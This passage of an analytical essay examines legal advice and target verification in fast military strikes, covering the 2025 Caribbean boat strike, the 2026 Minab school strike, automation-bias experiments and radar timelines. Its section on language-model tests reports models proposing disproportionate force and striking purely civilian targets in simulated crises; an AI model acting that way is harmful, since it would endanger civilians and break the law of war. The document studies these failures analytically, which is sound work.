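"Necessary" is better read as meaning that the question is difficult than as meaning that there is time to ask it. On the second reading, a command that always worked too fast to consult anyone would never need a lawyer, which would defeat the purpose of the article. The first reading implies that if hard legal questions keep coming up with only minutes to answer them, the state should move lawyers closer to the decision or settle the questions earlier. The duty to advise on training fits this reading, because a platoon under fire can still use what it learned beforehand.

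The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but it employs many military lawyers, called judge advocates. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas describes them as embedded in commands across the armed forces.

### Four ways to give legal advice

Legal advice can reach a strike in four main ways. The times below are rough.

| Form of advice | Time needed when the decision comes | Main weakness |
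|---|---|---|
| Written review of a target file | Hours or days, before approval | The facts may change before the strike |
| A lawyer in the operations room | Seconds to a few minutes | One lawyer may have several strikes to follow |
| A lawyer on call | Several minutes, mostly spent explaining the case | The lawyer knows only what the caller passes on |
| Rules of engagement and training | None | Nobody can foresee every case |

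Written legal review is part of deliberate targeting. Huntley, the former strike-cell lawyer, writes that a judge advocate sits on the board that prepares planned targets, together with intelligence analysts, planners and weapons specialists. But the lawyer's clearance is based on the facts at the time of review, which may change before the strike.

Strike cells, which run dynamic strikes around the clock, also include a lawyer. Huntley says his work on identifying targets often consisted only of asking how recent the intelligence was, how reliable the source was, and what connected the person or building to the enemy. He wanted "specific and articulable facts", and found that when analysts had to explain their reasoning, they either confirmed it or exposed a gap. He also asked whether another weapon would meet the commander's aim with less harm to civilians. An analyst with good evidence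 could answer most of these questions quickly.

Huntley thinks this works only if the lawyer already understands the operation. In his view, a lawyer who waits in an office for questions has failed. In the earlier example of the vehicle heading for a town, the legal adviser needed 5 of the 13 available minutes. Suppose that reaching the lawyer took 1 minute, explaining the case took 3 and the answer took 1. If the command had given the lawyer a seat in the room to watch the same video from the start, only the answer would have taken time, saving 4 minutes. The lawyer would also have seen the second drone's pictures when they arrived.

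Troops under fire have no lawyer to consult on the ground, although the operations center that coordinates the aircraft usually has one. The officer calling for the strike relies on training and the rules of engagement. Huntley thinks that adding lawyers and training helped US forces obey the law, but that the real progress came from building the law into regulations and doctrine, which made it the commander's responsibility. Legal advice given through regulations and doctrine, whether right or wrong, can affect hundreds of strikes.

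### How the legal question narrows

Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers, argues in *The Kill Chain (II)* that rapid decisions in dynamic targeting affect both whether legal advice is possible and its content. He examines close air support, in which aircraft attack near friendly ground forces, and strikes supporting troops already in contact with the enemy. The people involved have to interpret self-defense, imminence and proportionality while the target moves and the situation changes. In Jones's view, dynamic targeting creates its own military "necessities" and its own legal standards. He adds that the latitude in these interpretations matters because dynamic targeting accounts for a high proportion of civilian casualties and friendly-fire incidents.

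The high proportion partly reflects how common dynamic strikes were. Huntley also disagrees with part of the argument, saying that the legal analysis is the same for both kinds of strike but is done faster and with fewer resources in dynamic ones. Both views could be right, since the law can stay the same while the lawyer is asked a narrower question.

Suppose a headquarters plans to attack the enemy's fuel supply. Its lawyer asks whether the fuel serves the enemy's forces, how many civilians are likely to be near the trucks, and whether destroying the trucks is worth the likely harm to those civilians. After this review, the headquarters issues a rule allowing crews to strike fuel trucks under military escort in a certain valley that week, if no more than two civilian deaths are expected and a colonel approves.

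When the next truck appears, the lawyer has to check the valley, the date, the escort, the estimate and the colonel's approval, which might take a minute. But nobody now asks whether destroying this truck is worth two lives. The truck may be nearly empty, or the enemy unit it supplies may have withdrawn that morning. The strike could follow the rule and still be unlawful, because the ban on excessive civilian harm applies to each attack.

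Huntley gives an example from the film *Eye in the Sky*, in which a commander is about to lose track of two suicide bombers while a girl stands outside their building. The commander consults her lawyer, who replies that because of the likely harm, someone higher in the chain of command must approve the strike. This doesn't settle whether the harm to the girl would be excessive.

Narrowing the question lets the lawyer rely on a rule written in advance. A rule that lawyers have debated for a week may be better than a judgment someone makes in 30 seconds, and different crews will apply it more consistently. To reduce the risk that the rule doesn't fit the case, the lawyer can also ask whether anything about the case would have surprised the people who wrote the rule.

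### The boat strike of September 2, 2025

Legal consultation seems to depend on more than having enough time. A US operation in the Caribbean is a useful test of this because the commander had time to consult a legal adviser and did so.

On September 2, 2025, US forces attacked a boat that they suspected of carrying drugs. The first munition exploded above the 11 people on board and left two men alive on the wreckage. TRT World's *Secret US strike footage shows suspected drug boat survivors killed* relays the account that two people familiar with the classified video gave Reuters. The survivors were shirtless, had no weapons or communications equipment, and tried and failed to turn the boat back over. Three more munitions then hit the wreckage and killed them.

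Turse (2025) reports in *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* that about 45 minutes passed between the first and second strikes. One of Reuters' sources said the video follows the survivors for about an hour. Between the strikes, Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of Joint Special Operations Command, consulted the command's senior lawyer. A military spokesperson confirmed to Turse that Bradley had told members of Congress that he sought his lawyer's advice and then made a decision.

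Her answer is less well established. An anonymous member of Congress told Turse that, according to Bradley, she considered a further strike lawful and nobody in the room objected. The public has only this third-hand account, not her exact response, and her answer would be hard to judge without the exact question.

People who surrender or are shipwrecked are protected from attack, provided that they do not resume fighting. According to Cebu Daily News' *US admiral ordered 2nd strike on alleged drug boat*, the Pentagon's law of war manual uses firing on the shipwrecked as an example of a "clearly illegal" order. The men waved their arms, and five people familiar with Bradley's briefings took this as a signal for help, rescue or surrender. A US official told Turse that Bradley did not see it as a "two-arm surrender". Even if he was right, the men may still have been protected, because shipwrecked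 people do not have to surrender.

Bradley's defenders rely more on the argument that the boat was the target. TRT World reports that he thought the cocaine on board was keeping the wreck afloat long enough for someone to recover it, and that he ordered more strikes to complete the mission. The White House said he acted within the law to make sure the boat was destroyed. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican who saw the video, said the men wanted to right the boat so that they could "stay in the fight". Castanet's *Lawmakers hear from Navy admiral who ordered attack* reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, saw two people "in clear distress" with no means of moving. The Washington Post had reported that Bradley was following a directive from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to "kill everybody", but the Pentagon's spokesman called that report false.

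If the wreck was a lawful target, the command still had to consider the men on it. The obvious precaution was to pick them up before attacking the wreck. US forces searched for survivors after two later strikes, recovering two people in one case, and the administration would have to show that a rescue was not feasible on September 2. A more basic dispute is whether the United States was at war with drug smugglers at all, as the administration claims. If it wasn't, the law of war didn't authorize the first strike either, and legal advice about the second came too late to prevent it.

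Lack of time doesn't explain this outcome. The commander asked for advice but didn't have to follow it, because US military lawyers have no veto. The starting assumptions probably mattered more. Hegseth has said that lawyers "up and down the chain of command" approved the campaign, and a lawyer advising mid-operation would struggle to reopen what they had already decided. She could still have objected to killing the survivors without disputing the rest of the campaign.

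One contested case can't show that consultation is useless. When a lawyer talks a commander out of a strike, it rarely makes the news, so the public mostly hears about consultations that failed to prevent harm. The DoD Inspector General (2026) announced in May an evaluation of how US Southern Command, which is responsible for the Caribbean, runs its targeting cycle. The project's title covers the whole cycle and does not mention the boat strikes.

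### The staff who supply the facts

A lawyer who has to judge whether civilian harm would be excessive needs to know who is in the area. US commands got some of this information from the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response program, which the Pentagon set up in 2022. Its staff studied civilian life in combat zones, and some acted as a "red team" that challenged proposed strikes. Their job was different from the lawyers', but cutting them leaves the lawyers with less information.

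Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), an article by ProPublica, reports that the program shrank under Hegseth from a little under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had 16 program staff and said it needed at least nine, but had one left when the war with Iran began. Its leaders had warned in a memo that cuts would raise the risk of misidentifying targets. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence (2026), the program's research and training center, reports that it has lost roughly two thirds of the 40 or so staff it had in January 2025.

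The DoD Inspector General (2026) reviewed the program in a May 13 report. The Pentagon's plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025. By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly met seven objectives and partly met the other four, but it fully met none by the deadline. Slow hiring and poor guidance from the program's steering committee had already caused delays before officials proposed shrinking or ending the program in February 2025. Hegseth had announced no formal decision by April 2026, but commands had already lost or reassigned staff, the steering committee had stopped meeting, and the Army had stopped paying for a shared database and for instructors who trained red teams.

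The DoD Inspector General concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. The under secretary for policy did not agree that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance, so the recommendation to create one remained unresolved. Just Security, a law and policy website, published the stronger claim that the Pentagon is violating its own policy and federal law.

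Defense One reports that an April 2026 proposal would restore the program with 70 full-time staff. Until someone does this work again, a lawyer with plenty of time may still be unable to find out whether families live in a building. Some senators have asked whether the cuts contributed to the strike on the school in Minab, but the Pentagon has not published its investigation.

### Software that flags legal problems

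Software could save lawyers some of the time they spend searching files. In 2022 the US Air Force was funding the company VISIMO to develop such a tool with legal experts at West Point. Federal News Network's *Military legal advisors are about to get a boost from artificial intelligence* (2022) describes a proof of concept that would read targeting packages, which are often long slide decks full of images, and help judge advocates review them faster. A newer tool might also read the order and flag possible legal problems within seconds.

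How much a flag can settle depends on the question:

| Question | What software could do |
|---|---|
| Is the site on the no-strike list? | Settle it, if the list and the coordinates are correct |
| Is the target inside the approved area and period? | Settle it |
| Does the estimate of civilian deaths exceed this commander's limit? | Settle it, but only for the estimate in the file |
| Is this person a fighter? | Point out old, missing or conflicting evidence |
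| Are these people surrendering or shipwrecked? | Alert someone to the possibility |
| Would the civilian harm be excessive? | Gather the relevant facts for a person to weigh |

A correct answer to one of the first three questions can still mislead. For example, a school may be missing from the no-strike list because nobody has added it, and the program would then correctly report that the school is not on the list.

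Proportionality is different because the law does not specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify. A programmer could set a limit, such as three expected civilian deaths per missile launcher, and the program could apply it instantly. But whoever chose the number would have made the moral and legal judgment without knowing which launcher or which civilians were involved. Experts cited by Lyngaas say that the technology is not ready to weigh acceptable civilian harm and that people should never hand this decision over to it.

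### What tests of language models found

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a test by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado in which eight language models received 322 prompts that openly asked for help with violations, such as targeting civilians or using banned weapons. Leading models could detect and reject these requests, though some refused curtly while others explained the law. In a real targeting file, a violation is unlikely to be this explicit.

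In a harder test, *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed, and asked for a military course of action. The scenarios contained legal difficulties such as human shields and military targets next to protected buildings. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the law in 92 percent of the situations that tested compliance, and the worst, a small model, in 31 percent. Models that noticed the relevant legal limits tended to respect them, so Li and colleagues attribute most violations to models not noticing those limits. The most common violation was disproportionate force, at 38 percent of the total.

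The small models matter for fast strikes because they can run on a laptop without a connection to a data center. They took between 17 and 31 seconds on average, and even the quickest versions finished within 5 seconds in fewer than 15 percent of cases. Compressing models to make them faster also lowered their legal compliance, in one case from 31 percent to 7.5 percent. Li and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced violations, but it also takes time.

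These scores warrant some caution. Military law experts turned proportionality into a checklist so that language models could mark the answers, which removes much of the difficulty of judging it. The three models that marked the answers were also among the nine being tested. The tested models also had to propose actions, whereas a legal flagging tool would review someone else's proposal, which may be easier.

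The same difference limits what can be learned from *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), which reports 90 simulated crises. Older models played national leaders and chose actions from a list that included strikes on military, dual-use and civilian targets. Gemini 2.5 struck at least one purely civilian target in about 17 percent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third, and Llama 3.1 in about 67 percent. The models differed much less in how often they struck dual-use targets such as power plants and ports, where the legality of a strike depends on the circumstances. Expected civilian deaths per strike on civilian or dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

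A more useful test would give a model realistic targeting files, some with a planted legal fault. The testers would count missed faults and false alarms, time the answers, and have military lawyers review the same files under the same deadlines.

### When no lawyer is free to answer

False alarms matter because each one takes up a lawyer's time. Lyngaas reports that retired General Erik Kurilla, a former head of US Central Command, told an audience that the command had built a system able to strike over a thousand targets every 24 hours. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed targets have a real legal problem, and that the software catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990, or about 50. The lawyer would then receive about 59 flags, of which about one in seven would be real.

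At 10 minutes each, the flags take almost 10 hours, so a desk with one lawyer on duty at all times could handle them if they arrived evenly. But if 12 arrive in one hour, five minutes apart, the last waits almost an hour for the lawyer. If every target has a 13-minute window and the lawyer takes the flags in order, only the first answer arrives in time. After enough false alarms, a tired lawyer may also start clearing flags without reading them properly.

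Some flags can be resolved without a lawyer. The headquarters that restricted a site can rule on an exception, and the engagement authority can renew an expired approval. A flag about proportionality can go straight to the commander, who has to make that decision anyway, but it should give a specific reason, such as "the estimate is two civilians and the video shows six". This leaves the lawyer more time for questions of law. A lawyer at another headquarters could answer some of those questions, but would need a briefing first.

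Lawyers will still leave some flags unanswered, and the command needs a rule for those. A planned strike on a building should wait for an answer. When troops are under direct fire, the flag should reach the officer only as a warning, while help goes ahead. If the command treated silence as consent in every case, flagged strikes would go ahead without legal review whenever the lawyers were busiest.

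An unanswered flag can also have legal consequences, because a commander who saw a correct flag and carried on would find it hard to plead ignorance, even though the flag doesn't prove that the attacker must cancel or suspend the strike. Commands therefore have an incentive to make the software less sensitive, so any change to its settings should leave a record that investigators can check.

In the example, the software also misses one of the ten real problems, and hurried staff may take the absence of a flag as legal approval. The display should therefore list the checks the software ran, such as "not on the no-strike list, inside the approved area", and should not label the strike "lawful".

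## When confirmation adds information

A staff that wants to be surer of a target usually asks for confirmation, which can mean three things. A second source may supply new evidence, such as drone video that supports what an informant said by phone. A second person may read the file and agree with it. Or the officer who has already decided may press a "confirm" button.

A step checks the target only if its result could change depending on what the target is. Video might show a school bus, for example, and a second reviewer might object. An officer who could press "cancel" but presses "confirm" whatever is on the screen adds no information about the target. Requiring him to press the button still prevents an accidental click from launching a weapon and records who took responsibility.

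A second signature gives a commander no new information if the second officer signs everything the first has signed. The value of a confirmation step depends on how much more often it produces an objection when the target is wrong than when it is right.

### How much a confirmation is worth

Bayes' rule is used to calculate how much new evidence should change a probability. As a hypothetical example, suppose a ship's radar picks up 1,000 unidentified aircraft over a long campaign, and 900 of them are hostile, so each contact starts with a 90 percent probability of being hostile. The crew sends each one an electronic query that friendly aircraft carry equipment to answer. Hostile aircraft never answer, but friendly ones also fail to answer 10 percent of the time, perhaps because the pilot has switched the equipment off.

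All 900 hostile aircraft stay silent, and so do 10 of the 100 friendly ones. Of the 910 silent aircraft, 900 are hostile, so silence raises the probability to 900 ÷ 910, or 98.9 percent.

Suppose a hidden fault makes friendly aircraft fail to answer 80 percent of the time. Such faults do occur in combat. Then 80 friendly aircraft are silent, and the probability is 900 ÷ 980, or 91.8 percent. The crew learns very little from the same silence. A crew that doesn't know about the fault would expect about 11 friendly aircraft among the 980 silent ones, but there are actually 80.

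The rule is shortest in the form of odds, where 90 percent is 9 to 1:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if hostile ÷ chance of the result if friendly)

With working equipment this gives 9 × (100 ÷ 10), or 90 to 1, and with the fault it gives 9 × (100 ÷ 80), or 11.25 to 1. These are the same answers as before. When a result is equally likely either way, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The same calculation works for people:

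| Result | Chance if hostile | Chance if friendly | Probability of hostile afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, equipment working | 100% | 10% | 98.9% |
| Silence, hidden fault | 100% | 80% | 91.8% |
| A careful second officer agrees | 95% | 40% | 95.5% |
| A second officer who nearly always agrees does so | 99% | 99% | 90% |
| The same officer presses "confirm" | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The careful officer fails to object to 40 of the 100 friendly aircraft but still prevents the other 60 mistakes. That officer also objects to 45 of the 900 hostile aircraft, which is a serious problem if those aircraft carry missiles.

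### Two reports from one database

Whether asking the same question again helps depends on why friendly aircraft fail to answer. If they miss queries because of random interference, only 1 in 100 will miss two in a row, and a second silence raises the probability to 900 ÷ 901, or 99.9 percent. If their equipment is broken, the same 10 aircraft stay silent however often the crew asks, and the probability stays at 98.9 percent.

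A second intelligence report adds no information if it takes its label from the same database as the first, because it repeats the same mistakes. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 buildings, 900 are military and 100 are civilian. One source labels all the military buildings correctly but also labels 20 of the civilian ones as military, so a building it labels military has a 97.8 percent chance (900 ÷ 920) of being military. A second source with the same error rate but independent mistakes would mislabel only about 4 of those 20, so a building that both sources label military has a 99.6 percent chance (900 ÷ 904) of being military. If the second source instead took its labels from the first, it would repeat all 20 mistakes, and the chance would stay at 97.8 percent.

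Staff can easily miss that several items repeat the same record, because the copies look different. A map layer, a target folder and a briefing slide may all come from one entry that an analyst typed years ago. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that the Maven Smart System combines more than 150 data inputs. An officer who sees a site marked as military in several of them needs to know how many share an origin. Software could trace the origins and show, for example, that four entries all come from one 2019 record.

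Sources can also overlap in part. Two analysts who study the same photograph separately may catch each other's misreadings, but neither can tell from it whether the building has changed since it was taken. A staff can test any pair of reports by asking whether the second is likely to be wrong for the same reason if the first is wrong.

### Positive identification and the last look

Positive identification depends on facts that go out of date at different speeds. If a truck disappears behind a row of houses for a minute, the crew may start tracking a different truck on the other side, so it has to identify the truck again. A barracks doesn't move, so its identification can stay correct for years, though it becomes wrong if the building is turned into a clinic.

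Staffs recheck an approved target before release to confirm that the object in front of them is the one in the file and that it is still what the file describes. Identifying the object is often the harder part when the target is a truck. Matching the coordinates immediately identifies a building, but a recheck that stops there will pass the building even if its use has changed.

The danger of an old file depends on how often buildings change use. If 1 percent of the military buildings on a list passed into civilian use each year, about 68 out of 1,000 would have changed after seven years. A recheck against fresh images that caught 80 percent of the changes would leave about 14 wrong targets, while checking only that the coordinates matched would leave all 68.

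Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes an earlier US practice of using several intelligence sources and confirming that a target was lawful before approving it. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, draws on former military officials to report that reviewers look over the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a planned strike. If they notice something odd, they flag the site for software that can compare satellite images in fine detail.

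That order has a weakness, because a reviewer who sees only an old image has nothing odd to notice. Comparing old and new images of every target first, then showing people the differences, would be better. This looks feasible even without software, if recent images exist. At 15 minutes per target, comparing images of 1,000 targets takes 250 hours, or one 12-hour shift for about 21 people.

### The school at Minab

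On 28 February 2026, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran, and its grounds. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

The school was a fixed, planned target, the type for which a recheck should work best. It shared a block with Revolutionary Guard navy buildings, which Just Security describes as lawful targets. An analyst who asked whether the site was military could therefore have received an answer that was right for most of the block but wrong for the school.

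The building's use had changed years before the strike. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that satellite images from 2013 showed the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. A US analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Staff reviewed the building again in later years without updating that database.

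The Pentagon had not published its findings by mid-October 2026, so little is officially established. In March The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding that US forces were responsible and had derived the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. In a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a US official and a person familiar with the targeting confirmed that the initial investigation pointed to the US military. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran doesn't possess. US responsibility is therefore well supported, and the outdated record appears in every detailed account.

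Most of the rest comes from anonymous officials. The most serious allegation, which CNN reported in July in an article carried by KEYT, is that commanders bypassed warnings in the databases. According to Straight Arrow News's summary, the systems marked some Iranian records as outdated and in need of review, and three sources said senior commanders approved some of the strikes anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

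If that account is right, a check worked and commanders overrode it. It would help to know how many records had the same warning. If nearly all of them did, nobody could have used the warning to tell the school apart from the other sites, but it would have been a strong reason to get new pictures of every site on the list.

| Possible check | What it could have shown | What has been reported |
|---|---|---|
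| Age warning in the database | The record needed review | Commanders bypassed such warnings, according to CNN's sources |
| Comparison of old and new images | A fence, a separate entrance, a playground | It is unclear whether anyone requested one |
| The 2019 analyst's note | The site had changed | The note stayed in a separate system |
| Review by civilian-harm staff | Who used the building | None of them reviewed the site, according to officials |
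| Search of public listings | A school at this location | Reuters found it in Iranian business listings |

The Free Press Journal reports a New York Times finding that targeting officials used images about seven years old that did not show the school. That doesn't quite fit with commercial images from 2018, which already showed the pitch and the play markings. The military's images may have been older than reported or not detailed enough, or someone may have misread them. If someone misread them, newer images would have helped only if a different person had studied them or compared them with older ones.

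Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* reports that investigators have focused on why the intelligence was outdated and whether anyone double-checked it. A July letter from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) states that the school was on lists of "verified targets", but nothing public explains what the verification involved. People evidently reviewed the record more than once, though there is no public evidence that anyone compared it with a new source before the launch.

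Officials said the pace of the first day's strikes, set by the attackers' own schedule, left less time to complete checks. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped staff cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. But evidence of a school had been available for about eight years. If staff could not recheck the building in time, they could have left it off the first day's list and looked at it again later, since it was a fixed target.

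### What part AI played

In March 2026, officials quoted by The New York Times called AI an unlikely cause of the strike, according to Gizmodo. The former officials who spoke to Albergotti blamed the people who had gathered the intelligence and built the target lists. They thought software that examined the imagery more closely, or even a simple internet search, could have prevented the strike. Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery.

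According to officials cited by Zee News, some Central Command staff expected Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". These accounts are compatible. There is no public evidence that the software malfunctioned, and it may have worked as designed while people relied on it for something it didn't do.

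The missing alarm is then similar to the silent aircraft. If a system checks for outdated records and finds most of them, the absence of an alarm is good evidence that a record is current. If it doesn't check for them, an alarm is equally unlikely whether the building is a barracks or a school, so the absence of one is no evidence that the record is current. The staff would have needed to know which kind of system they had.

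Lawfare argues that a deeply flawed process for selecting targets was at fault, whether or not AI was part of it. That seems right but incomplete, because the process also includes what staff believe about their software. If officers think a program has checked the age of the intelligence, they have less reason to check it themselves.

Palantir has since added functions that re-review the underlying intelligence and flag anything that would disqualify a target, and a person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. Their value depends on which data they can access. A program confined to the old database could find contradictions within it, but would not find a note in another system. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for human review. A public map can add information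 even if it contains more mistakes than a military database, because the mistakes are probably different. An enemy could list a headquarters as a school, so a mismatch should lead to a closer look rather than automatic removal of the target.

It remains unknown whether software proposed or ranked the school, what the last human reviewer saw, and whether a warning about this record was on the screen when someone approved it. These points also affect the legal judgment. Gary Corn, a former Pentagon lawyer, told Lyngaas that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system. A UN-backed fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, while the White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council's work. If commanders overrode a warning about this site, the error would be much harder to defend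 as reasonable.

### How people treat a machine's advice

Automation bias is over-reliance on automation, which includes following wrong advice and failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is premature distrust of a machine. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested for both in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Everyone in the public sample was 25 or younger and had attended university.

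Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings, its wing tips and its tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could work out the answer from the picture.

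| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Predicted chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row better shows how people respond to bad advice, because the first also counts rounds in which the advice was good. The second row also adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, and trust in and experience with AI. Practice scores matter because cadets got 77 percent of their practice rounds right and the public only 52 percent. The cadets still did better after the adjustment. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may be the reason, but they can't prove it. The three years between the surveys may also explain some of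 the gap.

Kahn and colleagues read the third row as widespread algorithm aversion, but that probably overstates it. The 516 rounds are close to the 519 expected if every easier round with AI advice counted (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 percent). If so, the figure includes cadets who had no reason to switch because their first answer was right and matched the AI's advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

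Cadets were also more responsive to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still undergoing tests. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to them. Deferring more to a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is accurate, but at Minab, if the officials are right, staff were wrong about what the system had been built to find.

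An earlier study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), found much more deference. Across two experiments, Holbrook and colleagues had more than 500 people play the operator of an armed drone. Participants saw pictures of enemies and civilians flash past, then had to remember which kind a particular target was and decide whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent.

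The tasks may explain much of the difference. Holbrook's participants could check the robot's opinion only against a fading memory. In the easier West Point rounds, people could see the features and compare them with a guide. People may defer more when they have no evidence of their own. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two studies also differed in their participants, advisers and rules.

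Neither study measures the effect of time pressure on its own. The West Point participants had either 10 or 7 seconds, but the difficulty of the images also varied, and Kahn and colleagues do not report the effect of time separately. Holbrook and colleagues varied how humanlike the robot was, not how long people had to decide. The West Point study also could not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no alert. Officials describe that kind of error at Minab, where staff expected the software to catch outdated intelligence and it did not.

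A better experiment would give officers the same realistic target files, with a time limit randomly set at either one minute or ten. Some files would contain an error that the software had missed. The researchers could then measure how many errors officers find without a prompt, and whether the shorter limit makes them find fewer.

### Prompts that could work in minutes

People are likely to confirm a prompt without reading it if it appears for every target, asks only "Are you sure?" and shows nothing except the recommendation they have just seen. Accurate software may make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An officer who has confirmed 300 correct targets in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Approvals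 in Gaza reportedly took 20 seconds, which would have left little time for anything more than such a prompt, though Kahn and colleagues consider that account probably incorrect.

A better prompt asks for the reviewer's own identification before it shows the machine's. The West Point participants identified aircraft in simple pictures in 10 seconds or less, and a building might take a few minutes. The reviewer's agreement is then some evidence that the identification is correct, because the reviewer could not copy the machine's answer. But if the reviewer works from the same outdated image as the software, both can make the same mistake, so the reviewer needs a recent image or at least the date of the old one.

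A prompt can also present one specific conflict and show the evidence beside it. For the school, it might have read: "This record is seven years old. A public listing shows a school here." The reviewer could compare an old and a new image and answer within minutes. Such prompts should be fairly rare, so software should first resolve simple mismatches such as duplicate entries or different spellings of a street name.

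If nothing in the file can settle the doubt, the prompt should go to someone who can get new evidence. In the earlier example of the vehicle heading for a town, 13 minutes were available, and a second drone with a better camera could report within 6. The crew would see the vehicle from a new angle, whereas asking the commander to confirm would only add another opinion on the same poor video.

An unanswered prompt, like an unanswered legal flag, should hold up a planned strike on a building. A commander should be able to override the prompt, but only by naming the warning and giving a reason, such as a new image that shows soldiers inside. "Expediency" would not be enough, because it gives no evidence about who is in the building.

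## Air and missile defense, where decisions take seconds

The crew of a warship may have less than a minute to decide how to respond to an incoming missile. They can't postpone the decision, as a reviewer can who still has doubts about a building after a few minutes. But several of the worst recent air defense errors came from crews who mistook an aircraft for a missile, and more time would not have prevented all of them.

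### From the horizon to the ship

A sea-skimming missile flies a few meters above the water, so the curve of the earth hides it from a ship's radar for most of its flight. Pythagoras' theorem gives the distance at which it appears. If an antenna stands at height *h* on a sphere of radius *R*, its line of sight touches the surface at a distance *d*, where

(*R* + *h*)² = *R*² + *d*².

Because *h* is tiny compared with *R*, *d* is almost exactly √(2*Rh*). The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downward, and engineers allow for this by treating the earth's radius as a third larger than it is. With *h* in meters, *d* is then about 4.12√*h* kilometers. The missile has a horizon too, so the two distances add up:

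radar horizon in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

A radar 20 meters above the water can detect a missile flying at an altitude of 5 meters from about 27.6 km away. A missile at 300 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds. One at 850 meters per second takes about 32 seconds.

The crew can't use all of this time to decide. Suppose, using invented figures, that the crew wants to destroy the missile at least 5 km from the ship, the ship's radar needs 8 seconds to establish a reliable track, and its interceptor takes 4 seconds to launch and 5 to reach the missile.

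| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the horizon to the ship | 92 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Time until it is 5 km away | 75 seconds | 27 seconds |
| Tracking, launch and interceptor flight | 17 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Left for the decision | 58 seconds | 10 seconds |

Against the slower missile, the crew could ask another ship a question and wait 20 seconds for the answer, but a question that takes 10 seconds uses up the whole window against the faster one. The crew might also want to see whether the first interceptor hits before firing a second. If seeing the result takes 3 seconds, the window for the first shot shrinks to about 46 seconds against the slower missile, and there is no time for a second shot against the faster one.

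The formula uses the square root of the radar's height, so doubling the height to 40 meters adds only about 25 seconds against the slower missile and 9 against the faster one. A radar plane at 7,500 meters, however, has a horizon of about 366 km for the same target, and the slower missile takes 20 minutes to fly that far. The plane's radar may not be powerful enough to detect a small missile at that range, and the enemy may launch from much closer. Still, a radar plane already in the air can give the crew far more time than they could gain by deciding faster.

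### The Red Sea, 2024

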